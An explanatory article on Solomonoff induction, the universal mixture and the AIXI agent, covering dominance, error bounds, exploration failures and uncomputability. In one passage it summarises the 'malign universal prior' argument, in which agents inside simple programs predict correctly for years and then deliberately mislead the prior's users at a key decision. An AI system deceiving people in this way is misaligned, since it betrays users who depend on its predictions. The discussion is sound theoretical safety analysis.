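# Solomonoff induction and the universal mixture in AIXI

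## What is Solomonoff induction, and how does it assign probabilities?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence when the source of the sequence is unknown. Infinitely many rules fit the bits 010101, and infinitely many of those rules continue with 1, although most people would bet on 0. A Bayesian forecaster gives each candidate rule a prior weight before seeing any data, multiplies that weight by the probability the rule gave to the data, and uses the new weights to average the rules' predictions. The forecaster must still choose which rules to include and what prior weights to give them. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed including every rule that a computer program can express and giving more weight to rules with shorter programs.

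AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses Solomonoff induction to predict which observations and rewards would follow each course of action. It then acts to maximise its expected reward.

The restriction to sequences still allows Solomonoff induction to handle many kinds of problems. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and concept learning all reduce to predicting how a string of past data continues.

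### Origins

Solomonoff set out the idea in 1960, in a technical report for the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. As Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011), he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, without the shortcomings he saw in the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, whose courses he had attended in Chicago. The report starts from the rule that a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits gets probability 2^(−n). But if every binary string of length n has weight 2^(−n), the weights sum to infinity, because there are 2^n such strings and so each length contributes a total of 1. Solomonoff therefore added an ad hoc factor that shrinks the weight of long strings.

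A two-part paper followed in 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) offered four models of induction. One of them derives prior probabilities from the lengths of the inputs that a universal computer needs to produce a sequence. He wrote in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented."

Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin, in papers of the later 1960s, independently proposed the length of the shortest program as a measure of complexity. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness. Solomonoff had the idea first, but Vitányi notes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that program length was only a side product of his work on prediction. The measure is now named after Kolmogorov.

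The rigorous framework came from Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin, in a 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin and a 1971 dissertation. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin wanted a natural setting for studying complexity and randomness, and at first found Solomonoff's informal arguments hard to follow. In a letter to Kolmogorov, reprinted in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Levin traces the theory's central universal function to the article with Zvonkin. Current work such as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still uses definitions of this kind.

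### From coin flips to probabilities

The construction begins with a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any Turing machine T, then an input for T, and produce what T would have produced. The theory fixes one universal machine, called the reference machine, and measures all program lengths on it.

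The reference machine has to detect where the description of T ends and T's input begins. The descriptions therefore form a prefix-free code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords in such a code never exceeds 1. In this example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The values 2^(−length) can therefore serve as probabilities, which avoids the infinite sum in the 1960 report.

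Since a sequence of observations has no natural end, the theory uses monotone machines. A monotone machine reads a stream of input bits from left to right, computes on a separate tape, and writes a stream of output bits that it cannot change once written. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the English translation of his dissertation, Levin (2010) states the same property in terms of strings, where lengthening the input can extend the output but never alter what is already there.

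Now feed the reference machine an endless series of fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. Any particular program p of length ℓ(p) turns up at the start of the flips with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the machine has written x after reading p, but not after reading only part of p. Without this condition, the sum would count the same flips repeatedly. If 110 makes the machine write x, then so do 1100 and 1101, but the event "the flips start with 110" already includes both. After x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x).

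These predictions need not add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output. Consider a small monotone machine that reads one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine copies the rest of its input to the output. If the bit is 1, it writes a single 0 and then loops forever. When the input bits are fair coin flips, the output begins with 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, with 00 with probability 1/8, and with 01 with probability 1/8. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that the machine writes one 0 and then nothing more. The reference machine can run this machine and every other machine that stops producing output, so M loses probability in the same way. Such a function is called a semimeasure, which means that the empty string has probability at most 1, and the continuations x0 and x1 may together have less probability than x.

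Because M's probabilities can sum to less than one, Solomonoff preferred to rescale it into an ordinary probability distribution. Gács and Vitányi point out that the rescaled version is no longer lower semicomputable, meaning that it can't be computably approximated from below. M can be, by running all finite programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever a program has written x, we add 2^(−length) to a running total and ignore that program's extensions from then on. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). However, we can't know at any stage how far the total is from M(x), because a program that has written nothing for a billion steps may still write something.

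### The same function as a weighted sum

Levin's framework also allows a definition closer to ordinary Bayesian statistics. Take every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν as a hypothesis about the source, give each a positive weight w(ν), with weights that sum to at most 1 and are themselves lower semicomputable, and add:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

This is the universal mixture. Its hypotheses include every coin with a computable bias and every deterministic computable sequence. The semimeasure for such a sequence gives probability 1 to each prefix of the sequence and 0 to every other string.

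In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why the theory goes beyond computable probability distributions. A mixture of all computable distributions is not itself computable, so it falls outside the class. The wider class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does contain its own mixture. On this account, the probability that semimeasures can leave unassigned is mainly a formal necessity. Some researchers interpret it as the chance that the sequence, or the universe, ends, but Sterkenburg finds that hard to reconcile with a framework in which the sequence is meant to be able to encode anything, including an ending.

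The property that makes the mixture useful is dominance. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so dropping all but one gives

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x), for every string x and every hypothesis ν.

The constant w(ν) does not depend on x, so if the true source has weight 1/1000, the mixture gives data of any length at least a thousandth of the probability that the true source gives them. The error bounds for Solomonoff induction follow from this. M satisfies an inequality of the same form, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) derives directly from the coin flips. If the code for a given machine T is ℓ bits long, the flips begin with that code with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the reference machine then behaves exactly as T does.

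Textbooks had long treated M and ξ as interchangeable because each is at least a constant fraction of the other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of functions, apart from the value at the empty string. To get from M to a mixture, they sort the programs by the machine whose code comes first. Together, the programs that begin with the code for T contribute 2^(−length of the code) times the probability that T, run on coin flips, writes x. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises from some monotone machine in this way, a result that *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008) attributes to Zvonkin and Levin. The sorted sum is therefore a universal mixture.

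Conversely, we can construct a universal machine from the mixture's weights. We write each weight as a sum of powers of two and, for every term 2^(−k), assign the corresponding machine a codeword of k bits. The weights sum to at most 1, so Kraft's theorem guarantees that enough codewords exist. If a universal machine uses this code and its input bits are fair coin flips, it selects each hypothesis with probability equal to its weight in the mixture. Choosing the weights is therefore equivalent to choosing the reference machine.

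Dominance is a weaker condition than being a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others but is not a universal mixture. Every universal mixture leaks some probability at every string, because some programs run another program until it has written a set number of bits and then stop. The counterexample leaks none at the first bit, since it assigns probability exactly 1/2 to each value.

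### The shortest program and all the programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that produces x on the reference machine. A self-delimiting program is one whose end the machine can recognise without a marker. For a hypothesis ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below, and the mixture usually gives ν the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). Kolmogorov and Solomonoff independently proved that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

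K and M are easy to confuse because short programs matter most in both. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, whereas M(x) adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, including those that continue past it. The difference is substantial for a string of a million alternating bits. A program that halts after exactly a million bits must specify that number, but a program that alternates forever contributes the same amount to M(x) however long the string is. As the string lengthens, 2^(−K(x)) therefore approaches zero, while M(x) never falls below that amount.

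It is fairer to compare M with the shortest monotone program whose output begins with x, which need not halt. Its length, Km(x), is never less than −log₂ M(x), because the program contributes one term to the sum that defines M(x). Gács and Vitányi put the gap at no more than about 2 log Km(x), so the shortest program alone and the full mixture assign similar probabilities to whole strings. However, no constant bounds the gap for all strings, and similar probabilities for whole strings imply little about individual predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities.

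*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights each hypothesis by the total probability of hitting on any code for it, rather than by its shortest code. A hypothesis with a great many long codes can then receive more weight than its shortest code alone would give it. The essay favors this weight because it is easier to justify, but acknowledges that it is probably not lower semicomputable and that a change of machine can alter it by more than a constant factor. The shortest-code weight, 2^(−K(ν)), is lower semicomputable and changes by at most a constant factor.

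### A toy mixture

For example, suppose a fair coin has a 2-bit code, "alternate 0 and 1" a 3-bit code, and "0, then 1 forever" a 5-bit code. These hypotheses have weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Each later column multiplies the weight by the probability the hypothesis assigns to the string at the top of that column.

| Hypothesis | Weight | 01 | 010 | 0101 | 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
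| Alternate 0 and 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 0, then 1 forever | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13/32 | 7/32 | 5/32 | 9/64 | 17/128 |

After 01, the probability that the next bit is 0 is (5/32) ÷ (7/32) = 5/7, or about 0.71. After 0101, it is (17/128) ÷ (9/64) = 17/18, or about 0.94. The coin started with twice the weight of the alternating rule, but its weight halves with every bit, while the alternating rule keeps all of its weight because it predicted each bit correctly. A hypothesis with a long code can also catch up. If the data had been 011, the coin and "0, then 1 forever" would each have had a weight of 1/32, although the coin started with eight times the weight.

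This mixture is not universal. Given 001001001…, it discards both deterministic rules at the second bit and predicts 1/2 from then on. The universal mixture also contains a hypothesis that repeats 001, whose share of the weight would approach 1 as more data arrived.

### Does the mixture formalise Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and many authors hold that Solomonoff gave it an exact form. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior satisfies both Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations, because it gives every hypothesis a nonzero weight and gives simpler ones more. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* tries to derive the razor. It assumes only that the history of the world is the output of a randomly chosen program. A hypothesis with a code of ℓ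 bits then has a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ), even though the derivation doesn't assume a preference for simplicity.

Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics but doubts that simplicity plays any role in it. One of his reasons is that replacing the fair coin with a biased one leaves the class of universal functions unchanged. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, the program 111 has probability 0.729 and the program 000 has probability 0.001, though both are three bits long, so length no longer determines a program's weight. The argument builds on a theorem of Levin's, given in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), that any computable source of random bits can replace the fair coin as long as it gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. Short programs are therefore only one way to express these functions.

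His more serious reason concerns the proofs. Solomonoff induction is appealing because its predictions converge to the truth for every computable source, but the proof uses only dominance, which holds for any positive weights. Gács and Vitányi, who admire the theory more, also say that Solomonoff's convergence theorem relies only on dominance, and they add that the argument extends to any countable family of hypotheses.

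The toy mixture supports his claim. If we exchange the weights of the two deterministic rules, so that "alternate" has 1/32 and "0, then 1 forever" has 1/8, the probability of a 0 after 01 is 2/7 instead of 5/7. The mixture now gives the lower probability to the correct next bit of an alternating sequence. The probability of a 0 rises to 5/6 after 0101 and to 17/18 after 010101. The original weights gave 17/18 after 0101, so cutting the rule's weight to a quarter delayed the learning by two bits.

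So simplicity affects how soon the mixture learns, not whether it does. This still gives defenders of Occam's razor some support, since speed matters when data is finite. Up to a constant factor, the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are also at least as large as any other lower semicomputable weights, so no other choice of that kind can guarantee much faster learning in all cases. But the constant can be large, and it depends on the reference machine. On another machine, "0, then 1 forever" could have the 3-bit code and "alternate" the 5-bit one, which is the exchange just described.

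## Which of Solomonoff induction's guarantees does AIXI inherit?

A hypothesis with a longer code can take longer to learn, but dominance bounds the error this delay can cause. Solomonoff proved this bound in 1978 for binary sequences. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (2001) simplifies the proof and extends it to any finite alphabet.

### The error bound

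The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the mixture ξ is from the true source μ. For strings of n bits, this is

D(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(x) log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)), summed over all strings x of length n.

Each term compares the probabilities that μ and ξ give to the same string and weights the comparison by μ(x), so the sum is an average over data from the true source. The divergence is zero if ξ and μ agree on every string, and it is in bits because the logarithm is base 2.

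With the usual weights, dominance means that ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), so the base-2 logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most K(μ). The divergence is the average of that logarithm under μ, so it is also at most K(μ) bits, however long the strings are.

By the chain rule, the divergence over n bits is the sum of n expected one-step divergences, each of which compares the predictions of μ and ξ for a single bit. This follows because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum.

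It remains to convert divergence into prediction error. As Li and Teng (2026) state in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the squared differences between two predictions, added over all possible next symbols, come to at most ln 2 (about 0.693) times the one-step divergence in bits. For example, if μ is certain of a 1 and ξ gives it probability 1/2, the squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the divergence is 1 bit. Adding up the steps gives

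total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The mixture is only a semimeasure, but rescaling it into a probability distribution never lowers its probabilities, so the bound holds for the rescaled version too.

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is at most 69.3, however long the sequence is. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to this total, because the squared error is 0.01 for each of the two possible bits. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore below 3,500.

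*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a shorter argument for deterministic sequences. Each time the mixture gives the true next bit a probability below one half, its probability for the string so far falls by more than half. That probability starts at no more than 1, and by dominance it never drops below 2^(−100), because μ gives the true string probability 1. The mixture can therefore favour the wrong bit at most 100 times.

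If the source is random, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes, so the mixture is judged by how many more it makes. Hutter shows that if the informed predictor makes E errors on average, the mixture averages at most 2H + 2√(EH) more, where H = K(μ) ln 2. With K(μ) = 100 and E = 10,000, that is about 1,800. The square root term comes from sources close to a fair coin, where a tiny error in the mixture's probabilities can make it favour the wrong bit. Leike proves that if μ's probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the excess is at most H/ε. If K(μ) = 100 and one of the two bits always has a 90% chance, ε is 0.4 and the excess stays below 174, however long the sequence.

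### When the errors come

The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. For example, a sequence of 10^100 zeros followed by ones forever has a short program, because 10^100 is easy to describe, but the mixture is nearly certain of another zero by the time the ones begin. There are always larger numbers that are also easy to describe, and a simple program could change its output at any of them. For this reason, as Leike notes, the mixture's confidence in the next bit of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. It is also impossible to calculate how much error is still to come, since K(μ) is uncomputable.

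The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior could be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs would try to manipulate whoever uses it. In Mark Xu's version, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a universe with simple laws has a short program, and some such universes would produce intelligent beings with goals. Those beings might realise that people elsewhere base decisions on the universal prior, and they could arrange part of their own universe to output the data those people have seen so far. A program's weight relative to the others doesn't fall while it predicts correctly, so theirs could be right for years and then mislead its users at one important decision. The strongest reply, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a program can compute only what programs can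 compute, so they can't use the prior or simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* still gives the argument some credence, despite many reservations, because Solomonoff induction ignores that any real predictor is part of the universe it predicts. In the discussion of that essay, one answer to the uncomputability reply is to cap the length and running time of the programs, which makes the prior computable and preserves close analogues of the error bound. The reply therefore works better for the exact prior, which nobody could run, than for the approximations that people might use.

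### From sequences to environments

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that its predictions do not affect. AIXI's actions change what it observes, so its hypotheses have to cover how the world would respond to each possible action. At every step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation o and a numerical reward r. An environment ν gives the probability of a series of percepts for any given series of actions, written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also require environments to be chronological, meaning that a percept can't depend on actions the agent has yet to take. The mixture has the same form as before:

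ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The coin-flip construction also carries over. The reference machine now reads the agent's actions from a separate tape, and ξ is the probability that it outputs the given percepts in response to those actions when fair coin flips determine the bits of its program.

AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the definition in one line, for an agent that lives for m steps and is about to choose its action at step k:

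aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The parentheses after each operator show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- **ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)** is the combined weight of all programs that would answer this whole series of actions with this whole series of percepts. The first k − 1 actions and percepts are the ones that have already occurred, so any program that disagrees with the history contributes nothing. This is how AIXI learns.
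- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the reward that the agent would collect from now until the end of its life.
- **Σ** averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and **max** picks the best action at each later step.
- **arg max** returns the best current action rather than the reward expected from it.

Computer scientists call this alternation of maximising and averaging expectimax. The order matters because the agent can see a percept before choosing its next action. Suppose the next percept will show which of two equally likely buttons gives a reward of 1. An agent that had to choose a button in advance would expect a reward of 1/2, while one that looks first gets 1. The formula gives 1 because the maximum over the later action is inside the sum over the earlier percept.

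Leike and Hutter discount later rewards so that the total stays finite for an agent with no fixed lifetime. They define the value of a policy after a given history as its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value under ξ.

### What AIXI learns about its own policy

The error bound applies to AIXI if its policy π is held fixed. Each action then follows from the history so far, so the true environment μ produces percepts just as a source produces symbols. Dominance still holds, meaning that for every history the policy can produce, ξ assigns the percepts at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns them. By the same derivation as before, the total expected squared error of AIXI's predictions along the history its own actions produce is at most K(μ) ln 2.

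Good predictions of the next percept aren't quite enough to estimate a policy's value, which depends on rewards far into the future. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that when ξ dominates μ, the two eventually assign nearly the same probability to every future event, however distant. In his 2005 book, Hutter used dominance to prove that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, a result called on-policy value convergence. He showed that the average error goes to zero. Leike strengthens this to convergence with probability 1 and extends it to other ways of learning the environment.

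The theorem concerns only the policy the agent follows. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI generally does not learn the value of "counterfactual actions that it does not take". A different policy might earn far more reward in the true environment, but if AIXI underestimates that policy's value, it has no reason to try the policy and may never receive the percepts that would correct the estimate.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Laurent Orseau, states that AIXI "inherits the optimality guarantees from Solomonoff Induction". Here, optimality means the lowest cumulative prediction error on average over all computable environments. The dominance argument supports this claim for the percepts that AIXI actually receives. The report also acknowledges that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. By definition,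 AIXI maximises the average reward over environments, weighted by the universal prior. The prediction guarantee does not bound how much reward AIXI loses in the environment it is in.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.6 each time the agent opens it. The right door leads irreversibly to a place where the reward is either always 1 or always 0, and the agent assigns prior probability 0.05 to the reward being 1. The expected reward per step is 0.6 for the left door and 0.05 for the right, so AIXI opens the left door.

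AIXI then opens the left door at every later step. Both hypotheses about the right door predict the same 0.6 on the left, so nothing AIXI sees can change the 0.05. From the first step, it predicts perfectly and correctly estimates its own policy's value as 0.6. But if the right door is the good one, AIXI loses 0.4 per step for as long as it runs. The prediction bound and the on-policy theorem both hold with zero error, but neither limits this loss.

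Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a difference of only 4.25 bits in program length. In prediction, those extra bits raise the upper bound on total squared error by about 3, but here they reduce the agent's reward by 0.4 at every step.

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain. The two-door example shows that it may never start, even with a 1-in-20 chance that it is missing the better option. It does explore when the risk is smaller. If the agent could leave the right door after one step, looking would have an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and an expected gain of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for every remaining step, so AIXI would look if it had at least 29 steps left.

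Hutter acknowledges in his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that a Bayes-optimal policy, one that maximises expected reward under its prior, need not approach the best achievable performance, citing a "Heaven&Hell example".

### Orseau's proofs

Irreversible choices are not the only cause of this trouble. One test is asymptotic optimality, which requires that the value of the agent's policy converge to the best value still achievable from the agent's current history. Hutter conjectured that AIXI achieves this in a time-averaged sense in all computable environments. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) refutes the conjecture, and Orseau published a fuller treatment in 2013.

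Leike gives a version of the proof without a trap. In an environment μ, the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or it can explore a corridor that gives 0 reward and leads back to the start. The corridor gets longer over time. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor takes up all but a fraction 1/t of its discounted future, so the value of its policy then is at most 1/t.

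Suppose AIXI explored this corridor infinitely often. The true value of its policy would come arbitrarily close to 0 at those moments, and by on-policy convergence AIXI's own estimate would too. But μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Staying put forever would earn 1/2 if μ is true, so it is worth at least w(μ)/2 under the mixture. AIXI always follows a policy with the highest value under the mixture, so its estimate can't fall below w(μ)/2. AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some step.

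Take a second environment that is identical to μ up to that step, after which exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has seen the same history in both environments, so it does not explore in the second either, and it earns 1/2 when it could have earned 1. The second environment is computable, and the mixture has given it a positive weight all along. Orseau uses the term "good enough effect" for this behavior, in which the agent settles on a strategy that seems good enough and never discovers that the world has changed.

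The result holds for every fixed prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, whereas in prediction any positive weights are enough for convergence. AIXI also fails the time-averaged version of the test, because it loses the same 1/2 at every step.

How serious the failure is depends on whether asymptotic optimality is a good standard. Leike reports a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy meets its strongest form, which requires convergence with probability 1, in all computable environments. Some agents with added exploration do meet weaker forms, so AIXI's failure isn't due only to an impossible standard. But an agent can meet the standard even after a disaster. An agent that opened the right door at once would pass in both two-door worlds, because once it is stuck with 0 forever, 0 is the best value it can still achieve. AIXI stays on the left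 and so fails in the world where the right door is good, although most people would also stay on the left if the odds against the right door were 19 to 1.

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem shows that AIXI's value approaches the optimum in some smaller classes of environments. Leike, who says that the original statement caused great confusion, spells out the condition. On the histories that AIXI's own actions produce, there must be policies whose value approaches the optimum in every environment of the class at once. The two-door example doesn't meet this condition. After any number of steps on the left, a policy that stays there falls short of the optimum by 0.4 if the right door is good, and a policy that switches falls short by 0.6 if the right door is bad.

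## How far from computable are the mixture and AIXI?

The error bound and the self-optimizing theorem assume exact knowledge of ξ, which no computer can supply. The reason goes back to an argument the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's target was Carnap's inductive logic. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can do both. For any computable predictor p, a simple procedure writes a sequence that p never learns:

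1. Compute the probabilities that p gives to 0 and to 1 as the next bit. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2.
2. Write a bit whose probability is at most 1/2, choosing 0 in a tie.
3. Show p the sequence so far and return to step 1.

The sequence is computable because p is. Yet p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, however much data it is given.

Laplace's rule of succession, for example, predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits that include k ones. This probability starts at 1/2, so the procedure writes 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the procedure writes 1. This returns the probability to 1/2, and the cycle repeats. The result is 010101…, so the sequence can be an ordinary one. The program for such a sequence is the program for p plus a few lines, so the sequence is about as simple as p.

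This is why a mixture of all computable distributions, which does learn every computable sequence, falls outside its own class.

### The mixture escapes, but its predictions do not

Levin's semimeasures avoid the problem in a way that Sterkenburg compares to a fact about functions on whole numbers. No program can list all and only the computable functions that return a value for every input. If one could, with the list f₁, f₂, …, then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and return a value for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list. A program can list all computable functions if the list includes those that run forever on some inputs, because g may then have no value at the input where it would have to differ from itself.

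Semimeasures extend this idea to probabilities. A program can list all monotone machines if the list includes those that stop producing output, which is why the universal mixture can belong to its own class. Putnam's procedure fails against the mixture because the procedure has to find a bit with probability at most 1/2. An approximation from below can establish that a probability is above 1/2, but never that it is at most 1/2, since the estimate may still rise.

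Prediction, however, uses the ratio ξ(xb)/ξ(x), where b is the next bit. The estimates of ξ(xb) and ξ(x) only rise, but the estimated ratio falls whenever the estimate of ξ(x) rises alone. This method therefore shows only that the ratio is limit computable, meaning that its estimates converge but a later one may be worse than an earlier one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contains the original proof that no other method can approximate the ratio from below.

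Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that no program can approximate the predicted probabilities from below. Suppose one could. We run it in parallel on 1, 11, 111 and so on, until it shows that after one of these strings the predicted probability of another 1 is above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless string of ones is computable and the mixture learns it. We write down that string and then a 0, repeat the search by adding ones after the 0, and continue forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but at each of its infinitely many zeros the mixture assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1. This contradicts the theorem that the mixture learns every computable sequence.

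Widening the class again to include all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument applies to them. Sterkenburg notes that the two arguments together rule out a universal predictor at every higher level.

### Levels of uncomputability

Those levels form the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts yes-or-no questions by the quantifiers needed before a computable test. A Σ₁ question asks whether some k passes the test, such as whether a program halts within k steps for some k. A search will eventually confirm a yes, but it may run forever if the answer is no. A Π₁ question asks whether every k passes. Σ₂ questions ask whether there is a j such that every k passes, Π₂ questions ask whether for every j there is a k that passes, and each further level adds one more alternation. Δₙ contains the questions that are both Σₙ and Πₙ. Δ₁ contains the computable questions,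 and Δ₂ contains the limit-computable ones.

A function f with numerical values is placed in the arithmetical hierarchy by how hard it is to decide whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction. Lower semicomputable functions are therefore Σ₁. Functions above Δ₂ cannot even be approximated without a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that decides whether any given program halts.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the following classes. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible value.

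| Object | Class | Can a computer approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture | Σ₁ | Yes, from below |
| Its conditional predictions | Δ₂ | Yes, in the limit |
| AIXI, original infinite-horizon definition | Δ₄ | No, for some reference machines |
| ε-optimal AIXI, same definition | Δ₃ | No, for some reference machines |
| AIXI, finite lifetime or recursive definition | Δ₃ | Not established |
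| ε-optimal AIXI, finite lifetime or recursive definition | Δ₂ | Yes, in the limit |

The classes for AIXI are upper bounds. In a 2012 survey, Hutter called AIXI's actions limit computable. Later work showed that AIXI as originally defined for an infinite horizon is not limit computable on at least some reference machines. An ε-optimal version is limit computable if its values follow the recursive definition explained below. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be of any use in guiding practical research, and only the ε-optimal version is known to meet that requirement.

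AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. The proof adapts Putnam's argument, using an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after it deviates. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be computable too, so the mixture would give it some positive weight w. As in Orseau's proof, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value would then approach 0, even though deviating would be worth at least w under the mixture.

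### Why planning adds levels

Ties cause part of the added difficulty. An agent chooses between two actions by comparing estimates of their values. If the true values differ, the estimates eventually settle in the right order, but if they are equal, the order may keep changing forever and leave the choice unsettled. This adds one level even for an agent that knows its environment. If that environment is a computable probability distribution, the agent's optimal policy is limit computable, while an ε-optimal policy is computable. An ε-optimal agent can ignore differences too small to matter, so its choice settles as the estimates converge.

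The infinite horizon can add another level. The original definition takes the expected reward over histories of m steps and then lets m grow without limit. Some hypotheses stop producing percepts, so the total probability of m-step histories shrinks as m grows, and rewards already received count for less. The expected reward can therefore fall as well as rise.

This definition also leads to odd choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition counts only histories that go on forever, so it assigns the first action a value of 0 and the agent prefers the second. Leike and Hutter instead use a recursive definition, which counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not the history continues. With non-negative rewards, the total never falls as m grows,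 and the extra level disappears.

### Death or ignorance

The recursive definition treats an environment that ends as one that gives reward 0 from then on. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the lost probability as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no percept can never act again. They prove that any policy's value is the same as it would be if death were a permanent state with reward 0.

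This makes the zero point of the reward scale important. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally leave the best policy unchanged. But an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that leads to certain death if all its rewards are positive, and seeks it out if they are all negative. Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk, because every percept it receives is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted death and no percept can be evidence for them. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it.

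Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance: when a hypothesis stops predicting, any probability distribution over what follows is possible. One way to value a policy is to take its lowest expected reward over all those distributions. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same value as interpreting the lost probability as death, because in the worst case every later reward is 0.

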